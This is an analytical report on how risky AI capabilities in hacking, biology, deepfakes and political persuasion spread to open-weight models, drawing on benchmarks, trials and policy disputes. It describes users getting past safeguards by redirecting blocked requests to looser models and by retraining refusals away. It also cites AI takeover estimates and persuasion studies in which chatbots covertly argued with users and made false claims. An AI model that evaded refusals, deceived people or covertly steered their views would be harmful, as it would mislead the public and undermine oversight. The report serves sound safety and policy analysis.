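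### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

A developer that can't or won't remove a skill can still decide whether and when to publish the weights. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which may have set a precedent. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

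During the delay, Z.ai shared the model with selected partners. Its safeguards included screening requests and monitoring the model's work, and it planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. *GLM-5.3*, on the German site KIberblick, reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

The model helped defenders somewhat. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Z.ai counted 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 software projects. But Anthropic later weakened the model's refusals, and Kumari reports that the model could still do most of its normal work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models.

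Some developers of biology models have published the weights but left some data out of training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were trained without certain viral data. OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of gpt-oss for extra safety testing, which included biology, then released them after concluding that the model added little to the danger from existing open-weight models.

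### The dispute over open weights

The July 2026 letter defending open weights had 77 signatories when Amodei replied and more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, signed the letter over the first weekend, while Anthropic did not sign.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights lower prices and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It adds that closed models are not inherently safe, since outsiders can't see how they fail and a breach of one affects everyone who relies on it. Its signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

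The letter's argument about defence is entirely about cybersecurity, and it never mentions biology. Amodei's reply for Anthropic takes its main counterexample from biology, where defence is much slower. Each side could be right about its own domain, and waiting for demonstrated harm is more defensible for software than for a pandemic.

Some observers had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on Chinese open-weight models to protect its business. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied this but conceded that a ban would shield American labs from competition. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he thought a ban would do little about the real threat, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He proposed instead to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety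 tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Such tests could treat domains differently, since a model might pass in biology and fail in hacking.

### What the law can restrict

Export controls have so far been less selective. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. The order applied to whole models, so it stopped people from using them to write ordinary software as well as to hack.

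Anthropic could obey because it controlled the service. Legal limits on open models have to take effect before publication, or apply to something other than the weights, such as chips.

Licences have a similar weakness, because people can ignore them. IlSoftware.it reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires certain large hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review, but a criminal running the model privately has no reason to comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. It also describes the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which focuses on safeguards before release because developers can hardly monitor an open model afterwards.

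If a dangerous skill can be separated from useful ones, a government could restrict that skill rather than the whole model. It could let a developer publish the weights only if the model fails a test of dangerous biology. Requiring models to fail a hacking test, however, might rule out any good programming model.

### When one developer holds back and another does not

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that one company's voluntary restraint doesn't stop another from publishing a model the first considers too dangerous. For example, within weeks of OpenAI's carefully tested release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

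Suppose, for illustration, that six developers are able to release a model with some dangerous skill, and that each independently has a 90% chance of leaving the skill out of each generation of models. The chance that all six leave it out of one generation is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Over four generations, the chance falls to 0.9²⁴, or 8%. If each developer's chance is 99% instead, the four-generation figure is 79%.

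Leaving out a dangerous skill therefore has a reasonable chance of working only where developers lose so little by it that nearly all of them would agree to do it. That may be true of biology in general-purpose models, because filtering had little downside in the experiments and most customers wouldn't notice. A company that sells models for drug discovery would be harder to persuade. A developer that leaves out hacking loses customers who want to secure their own software, and may also make its model worse at programming.

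Developers don't make these choices independently, which could help or hurt. A common standard would lead many of them to filter at once, but without one, each release gives the next developer a reason to be less careful. OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that other open models were already close to it. Wallace and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, worried that small increases in risk add up.

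Outsiders also have trouble telling which developers have filtered their training data. By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned removing harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed or how well that worked. A developer could wrongly believe it had left a skill out. Independent tests before release would catch some of these mistakes if the testers also tried retraining the model and giving it the missing documents.

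## Whether biology will follow

Hardly any developers of general-purpose open-weight models have shown that they kept hazardous biology out of the weights, and test scores suggest that most did not. How dangerous this is depends on the kind of help the models give. A model can supply *knowledge*, including advice on why an experiment keeps failing. It can do *computational design*, such as proposing a new protein that attaches to a chosen target. It can also guide *laboratory work*, where a person must handle cells, liquids and equipment.

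Expert-level knowledge, as far as tests can measure it, has already spread to open-weight models. The makers of many design tools published them from the start. It is still uncertain whether any model makes an untrained person much better at laboratory work.

### The virology test

Most biology tests for AI models cover academic facts. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that these tests miss troubleshooting, a major part of successful laboratory work. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025 to measure that skill.

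According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the virology test's 322 questions. Many came from problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the team chose questions that were hard to answer with a search engine. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material.

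Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. The experts could use the internet and answered questions only in their own specialities, but *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered.

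The strict scoring exaggerates the difference. Suppose that someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of getting a question with *k* statements right is then

*q*^*k*.

If an answer counts only when all seven statements are judged correctly, a person who is right about 80% of statements would score 21%, and a model that is right about 91% would score 52%. An expert who scores 22% and a model that scores 52% would therefore both be right about most statements, even though the model's score is more than twice as high.

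The result came years earlier than many specialists had expected. Most experts in a Forecasting Research Institute survey thought AI wouldn't match top virologists on this test until after 2030. Their error is a good reason to distrust long timelines for test scores, but a weaker reason to doubt their judgement of laboratory work, which the test doesn't measure.

### Closed and open-weight scores

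SecureBio now has several such tests. It ran them on an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model that OpenAI released to selected organisations that June. In November 2026, Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, along with the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which gives results on the same tests for Beam and 12 other open-weight models.

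| Test | What it covers | Typical expert | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting work with viruses | 22% | 52% | 54% | GLM-5.2, 56% (questions without images) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 56% | 60% | Kimi K3, 59% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of special concern | 31% | 65% | – | Beam, 61% |
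| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge, in free answers | 14% | 53% | 68% | Kimi K3, 48% |

The scores in the first row aren't directly comparable. The closed models took the full test, including questions with images, while Reflection AI used only the 107 image-free questions from a newer version. The experts did about equally well on both sets, but images may be harder for models than for people.

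Open-weight models have almost caught up with closed models on routine laboratory methods. Kimi K3, which government testers had access to by July, scored higher than GPT-5.5 did in April and came within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol.

World-Class Biology shows a much larger gap. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 56% on the questions it answered. None of the 13 open-weight models had reached that score by November 2026, which implies a lag of more than 11 months. But GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions. If those count as wrong, its score drops to about 47%, which Kimi K3 had matched by July, a lag of about seven months. The two organisations also graded the written answers differently, so neither estimate of the lag is precise.

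Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the lag in biology as careful as AISI's for hacking, which found four to seven months. SaferAI's estimate of "a few months" comes closest. A better estimate could draw on SecureBio's public dashboard of scores, which covers nine companies and more than three years. It would also need versions of the closed models that don't refuse, and the same questions and grading for every model.

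The scores are also a reason to be cautious about using hacking ability to predict biology ability. GLM-5.3 more than doubled the score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at building exploits, but scored below 52% on the virology questions, where GLM-5.2 scored 56%. With only 107 questions, the drop could be chance. Still, Z.ai's extra training apparently didn't improve the model's virology, even though it made the model far better at hacking.

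The exact lag in knowledge between open-weight and closed models may not matter much for misuse. Someone who needs expert advice on a failing experiment can get it from a model at expert level, even if a closed model knows more about rare subjects. All 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference score on the pathogen test. OpenAI released one of them, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, so by this measure expert-level knowledge has been available to download for more than a year.

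Most of these models also answer most high-risk biological requests. SecureBio has a separate set of 398 such requests that it thinks models should refuse. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused 65% of them, Meta's Muse Glimmer 77% and gpt-oss-120b 61%, while none of the other ten refused more than 36%. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66%, about as many as Beam, and that the best closed models refuse over 90%. Anyone who downloads a model can also train it to stop refusing.

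### Two trials with novices

A model with extensive knowledge does not necessarily make its user more capable. Two trials from early 2026 tested this with novices and got very different results.

Two studies compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave them biology problems to solve at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues gave them hands-on laboratory tasks that resembled parts of a virologist's work.

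| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer | Laboratory |
| Work | Eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Five practical tasks, some of which formed a core set |
| Main result | Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the core set |
| Estimated effect and 95% range | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 1.4 for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

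*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews both trials and concludes that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks. The two ranges in the last row don't quite overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, the ranges measure different kinds of success.

The need for hands-on skill is a more likely barrier. At a computer, a novice can submit the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which means the novices often made the results worse. The 4.16 figure largely measures how much better a model is than a beginner with a search engine. In the laboratory, the model can't do the work for the beginner, who has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it properly, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one with steady hands.

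The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. It had about 77 people in each group, and very few in either completed the core set. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The novices with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. The trial is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists.

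Newer models might help more, because models have improved at nearly everything since Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about ten percentage points higher than o3 on the virology test. If the novices failed because they couldn't do the physical work, knowing a little more virology wouldn't have been enough. Better vision could matter more, because a model that can see the bench doesn't depend on a beginner's description of it.

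According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues also describe, people overstate hands-on skill as a barrier, and current frontier models can accurately guide a user through a demanding procedure with a virus. But a novice could still fail with accurate guidance, and only another laboratory trial could settle the matter. No later trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' appears to have come out.

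### Later and smaller trials

Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI ran its own trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Each participant had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project, but did no laboratory work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an outside specialist graded the plans.

Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI treated this score as an outlier and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

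That conclusion is too strong. The trial had no group without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but couldn't measure how much either helped beyond a search engine. The outlier also deserves more attention than the average, because an attacker needs only one good plan. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from well under 1% to about 45%.

Comparing the model with Kimi K3 is a reasonable test of marginal risk, but it can't measure how much risk has built up over earlier releases.

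Novices may be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues expect users with some university training in biology to gain more than beginners, because trained users ask better questions and can judge the answers. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, and found at most a mild benefit that could have been due to chance. But Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes a planning exercise in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully workable.

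SecureBio's own specialists had a similar experience with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that doesn't refuse requests. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with work that could be misused, but they still had to make up for its poor judgement. If trained biologists benefit first, trials with novices will miss the earliest increase in risk.

### Specialised design tools

Besides general-purpose models, biologists use specialised AI tools that learn from data on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. Some predict the shape of a protein or the effect of a mutation. Others propose sequences that don't exist in nature.

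One survey that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The surveyors examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of those they considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, though that percentage comes from a small number of tools. The survey also found no correlation between how open a tool was and how useful it might be for misuse, so developers don't seem to have held back the more dangerous ones.

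Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological tools in another survey had any safeguards. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that developers who do add a safeguard often filter the training data. Evo 2, an open model of DNA, shows the limits of that method. Its developers left out viruses that infect people, but other researchers retrained it on 110 of them. The retrained model gained a modest ability to recognise immunity-evading variants of one virus.

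Anyone can download some of the best tools for designing proteins, and these tools have been public from the start. The result is the same as if the capability had spread from a closed frontier model to an open one, except that there was no lag and no adaptation time. Anyone who asks only when open-weight chatbots will catch up with closed ones is overlooking these tools.

The trend may now be reversing. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that University of Washington researchers released RFdiffusion3, an improved protein design tool, as open source in December 2025. Meanwhile, companies such as Isomorphic Labs were improving their own tools with private data and not releasing them. Teran expects the gap between open and proprietary tools to widen. If it does, future design abilities could spread more slowly than hacking abilities, because rivals won't have access to the private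 data.

### What the tools can and can't design

The strongest published results are impressive but far from a weapon. Scientists used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes worked. Later research suggests that such designs succeed only when they stay fairly close to known sequences. Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in experiments. A dangerous pathogen would need several properties at once, including the ability to multiply in people and spread between them, and a new sequence doesn't guarantee any of these.

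General-purpose models are beginning to do some of the same work. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, working on its own, designed new proteins that attach to a chosen target, and that laboratory experiments validated them.

Such designs are useful only to someone with a laboratory. Suppose each design has an independent 10% chance of binding to its target (an invented figure). A batch of 20 then has an 88% chance of containing at least one that binds, but someone has to make and test the designs to find out which ones do. Binding is also an early step in making a medicine, let alone anything harmful.

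The greater change may be in who can use the specialised tools. They used to require programming skill and some knowledge of computational biology, but an AI agent can now install one, run it and interpret the results. GovAI adds that agents let experts try far more designs than before. Open-weight agents are already good at some of this work. Reflection AI gave its 13 models ten DNA design problems, and 11 solved every problem at least once in three attempts, including three that never failed. Software did all the checks, and nobody made the DNA.

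The tools for biological design were already open, but few people were skilled at using them. Open-weight models are making that skill common.

### The sceptical case

Hacking happens inside a computer, so a good enough model can carry out the whole attack. Someone who downloads the model's weights then has nearly everything they need apart from a target. A biological weapon also requires materials, equipment, a place to work and somebody competent to do the work, none of which the download provides.

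The laboratory trial strengthens this argument. Hong and colleagues provided a laboratory, and participants had no need to hide their work, yet only about 6% completed the core tasks, which covered only part of a longer process. A real attacker would have to arrange everything alone, avoid suspicion, and recover from failures without being able to discuss them safely with a colleague.

Better advice can increase the risk even if laboratory work remains the main obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out. The chance of success is 0.2%. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, the chance of success quadruples to 0.8%.

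A sceptic should answer that the two chances aren't independent, because people with the laboratory skills to do the work mostly know how to plan it already, and people who need a model to plan it would fail in the laboratory. If so, the extra plans all go to people who can't carry them out. Whether the sceptic is right depends on how many people have good laboratory skills but lack the particular knowledge. Chan and colleagues think AI may help experts in neighbouring fields gain that knowledge. There are far more trained biologists than virologists, so this group could be large, though hardly any of its members would want to hurt anyone.

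Automation might also weaken the physical barrier. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design and run 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. The experts Teran interviewed said such laboratories can automate particular procedures but can't yet handle the variety of tasks a human researcher does. They thought systems that design, test and learn in a continuous loop might remove the need for laboratory expertise within two to five years.

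For now, the sceptical case is convincing about harm by novices but much less so about harm by trained people. No trial has shown that closed frontier models make beginners much better at laboratory work, so there is no proven skill of that kind for open-weight models to copy. A skill that consisted of better advice would spread to open-weight models as other knowledge has, but one that depended on robots would not.

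### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The research could also have led to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, so outsiders can't check its judgements.

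In one case, a company's platform let dozens of life scientists use Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Anthropic's filters blocked sensitive requests, the operator redirected them to rival models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In another case, the filters limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help.

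The filters worked less well on research outside the narrow area they protect. One customer of a reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Two other researchers used Claude to help design toxins, largely without interruption, because Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that filters can't settle such cases, since it is often impossible to tell the intentions behind highly technical work from the requests.

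These cases are weak evidence of danger from Claude, and Anthropic says they don't point to an imminent threat. They are better evidence about who wants this kind of help. The people who tried hardest to get it were trained scientists with laboratories, many in state-supported programmes, rather than the lone beginners whom most trials study. They also switched models quickly, so safeguards on one closed model are much less useful if an open-weight model can answer the same question.

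Anthropic also reports that in its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the answers it was trained on contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. If the finding is right, a closed model's refusals don't prevent rivals from gaining dangerous skills by copying its general reasoning.

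### When open release becomes too dangerous

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause many deaths, compared with a world in which only well-protected closed models can give that help. He still did not campaign against releasing them.

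Greenblatt estimated that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. In most years nobody would die. Most of the expected deaths come from a small increase, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. An increase of 0.1% would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase about three times as large or some much deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt called the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

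At a value of $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large, but still favored open weights overall because of a different danger, that AI systems far more capable than today's might escape human control. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thought open-weight models reduce it slightly by letting outside researchers study advanced systems and by making the public more aware of AI. A small reduction in a risk that large could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year.

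Greenblatt would not campaign for release either, because the deaths would be a grave harm and the benefit is uncertain. Greenblatt advised people worried mainly about AI takeover to press companies to keep their safety promises, filter out virology data and support better screening of DNA orders, rather than fight over open weights at this stage.

Greenblatt thought open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Greenblatt was less sure about biology, but thought open release would probably also be harmful if models could greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons.

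The argument depends on its estimate of the benefit to safety research. One reader replied that safety researchers had mostly used small open-weight models and hardly used the largest ones. If so, developers could publish small models, keep the large ones closed and preserve most of the benefit for a while. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. Someone who thinks AI takeover is very unlikely should reject the trade, because the remaining benefits would have to justify the deaths by themselves.

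It is unclear whether open-weight models have reached the level Greenblatt had in mind. In 2025 Greenblatt put the chance that o3 could substantially help amateurs at perhaps 35%, partly because of its virology score. Several open-weight models now appear to have at least as much virology knowledge as o3 did, which would suggest a higher figure. But in the laboratory trial, models from about the same time as o3 gave novices no measurable advantage on the core tasks, which would suggest a lower one.

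## Persuasion and impersonation

Faking a photograph, copying a voice and persuading people about politics don't require a laboratory. If laboratory work is the main barrier between biological knowledge and harm, harm should follow quickly in these domains once the skill is easy to acquire. This happened with fake sexual images but mostly hasn't with political persuasion, even though the best models now out-argue champion debaters.

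### Fake images and voices

AI image generation spread years before AI hacking did. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, a closed model that turns written descriptions into pictures, and banned users from making sexual images with it. About four months later, in August, Stability AI published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, which ran on a gaming computer. From then on, anyone with a copy could ignore a developer's rules.

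Users soon trained their own variants to depict particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 such variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the variants, and some targets were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because one person may download many variants and never use them, while another may make thousands of images with one. But the figures leave little doubt that ordinary users had gained the ability to make deepfakes of particular people.

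Voice copying took a similar course. In March 2024 OpenAI described a model that could imitate a speaker from 15 seconds of recorded speech, and decided not to release it widely. A start-up called Coqui had already published the weights of a voice-copying model in 2023. In January 2024 a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary.

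The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make nude images of real people without their consent, was a response to the misuse of a closed model. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the ban followed worldwide outrage over images people had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so xAI could have refused the requests, but keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee that its developer will apply safeguards.

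Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, and it has applied since 2 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such images or child sexual abuse material (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). They also may not sell a general system without reasonable measures to prevent this use. The ban also covers "deployers", who use a system someone else supplied.

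The ban should remove many apps from sale and push companies like xAI to add filters. It can do much less about Stable Diffusion and its variants, because people have been saving copies of them for four years. The AI Act also doesn't count someone who uses a system for private, non-professional purposes as a deployer. A teenager with a downloaded model therefore falls outside this ban, though other laws may apply.

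In this domain, the ability to make fake nudes led almost directly to harm. Michael McNamara, one of the negotiators, says in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that apps for making them exist to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, overwhelmingly women. A fake nude can do that even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, and even if only a few classmates see it. Someone trying to change an election, by contrast, has to reach and convince a great many people.

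### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, probably the largest study of the question. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. The models argued about 707 issues. The effect of a conversation is the difference in agreement, in points on the scale, between the people a model tried to persuade and a control group.

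Bigger models were more persuasive, but not by much. If one model's training used *R* times as much computing as another's, the expected difference was

1.59 × log₁₀ *R* points.

A model that used a quarter of its rival's computing would therefore score only about one point lower. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one further in some undisclosed way. That is more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing.

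The team also tried to make models more persuasive. It used over 56,000 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the reader's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This made open-weight Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. Training them to imitate the 9,000 or so most successful conversations made almost no difference.

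With the reward model's help, the smallest Llama in this experiment, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is the strongest evidence that persuasion can spread to small open models. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service, so the small model relied on a closed one throughout. To do without OpenAI, someone would have to train an open-weight replacement on a comparable set of conversations. A political party or an intelligence agency could afford that, but a malicious individual probably couldn't.

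The other method that worked was telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, which anyone can do. This raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have feared since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, never added more than a point.

The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims false. The false claims don't seem to explain the extra persuasion, because telling the largest Llama to invent facts made it less accurate without making it more convincing. Accuracy may have dropped because a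 model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes runs short of good ones.

### Debaters and canvassers

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analysed 18,978 conversations in which participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average.

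| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the topics and had about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

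No individual did better than the average AI. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could be chance.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

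In a separate experiment, the AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, but its canvassers normally work face to face and might do better that way than in text.

### Whether open-weight models have the skill

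All the AI persuaders in that study were closed models: two versions of Claude, two GPT models, Grok and Gemini. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, also all closed, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. It found that the models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

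Earlier experiments did include an open-weight model. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes studies in which researchers used models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek to argue for election candidates. The chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points.

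Several published studies estimate how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking, but none does so for persuasion. The lag is probably short, and may not matter. Larger models are only slightly more persuasive, and current open-weight models can also produce hundreds of words of argument almost instantly. Claude is more persuasive than Grok, which suggests that training matters, so a particular open model could still be a mediocre persuader. But a campaign that can shift opinion by 10 points per conversation has little reason to wait for a model that can shift it by 13.

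Persuasion is hard to separate from ordinary conversation, so a developer's main option is to train models to refuse some uses. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, but several other frontier models complied and raised people's belief in the theories. Anyone with an open-weight model can train away its refusals.

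### Getting people to listen

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. About a third of 3,160 people, chosen at random, received a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group received an unmodified chatbot, and a third received an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

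Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on the policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. People rarely ask a chatbot about any particular economic policy, so most of the covert group may have seen few of its arguments. The chatbot also had to stay unobtrusive, so it couldn't use the most persuasive approach, which is to make a large number of claims. Whatever the reason, Kalla concludes that experiments that require people to converse with a chatbot probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

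The 21-point shift in Kalla's experiment would probably shrink too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of the AI or the humans on donations. If the shift in Kalla's experiment faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain.

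Election campaigns are starting to learn how many people will voluntarily talk to a chatbot, because some now use AI to answer people who reply to their texts. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a story by the American radio network NPR, reports that about 5% to 10% of people reply, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That is at most one long conversation for every 50 people texted. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) gives one firm's totals as over 3 million texts and 35,000 conversations, or roughly one conversation for every 85 texts.

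A campaign that texts a million people might therefore get 10,000 conversations of some kind. If one in ten of the people in those conversations changed their mind, the campaign would win 1,000 supporters, or 0.1% of the people it texted. If the effect faded as it did among Hackenburg's participants, only about 150 would still be supporters months later. The campaign could limit this fading by texting just before the election, but its opponents could do the same.

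The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, accounted for both whether a person receives a message and whether they then accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives their estimate as $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, so nearly all of that money is spent on getting people to read them, and a cheaper or better model would hardly change the total.

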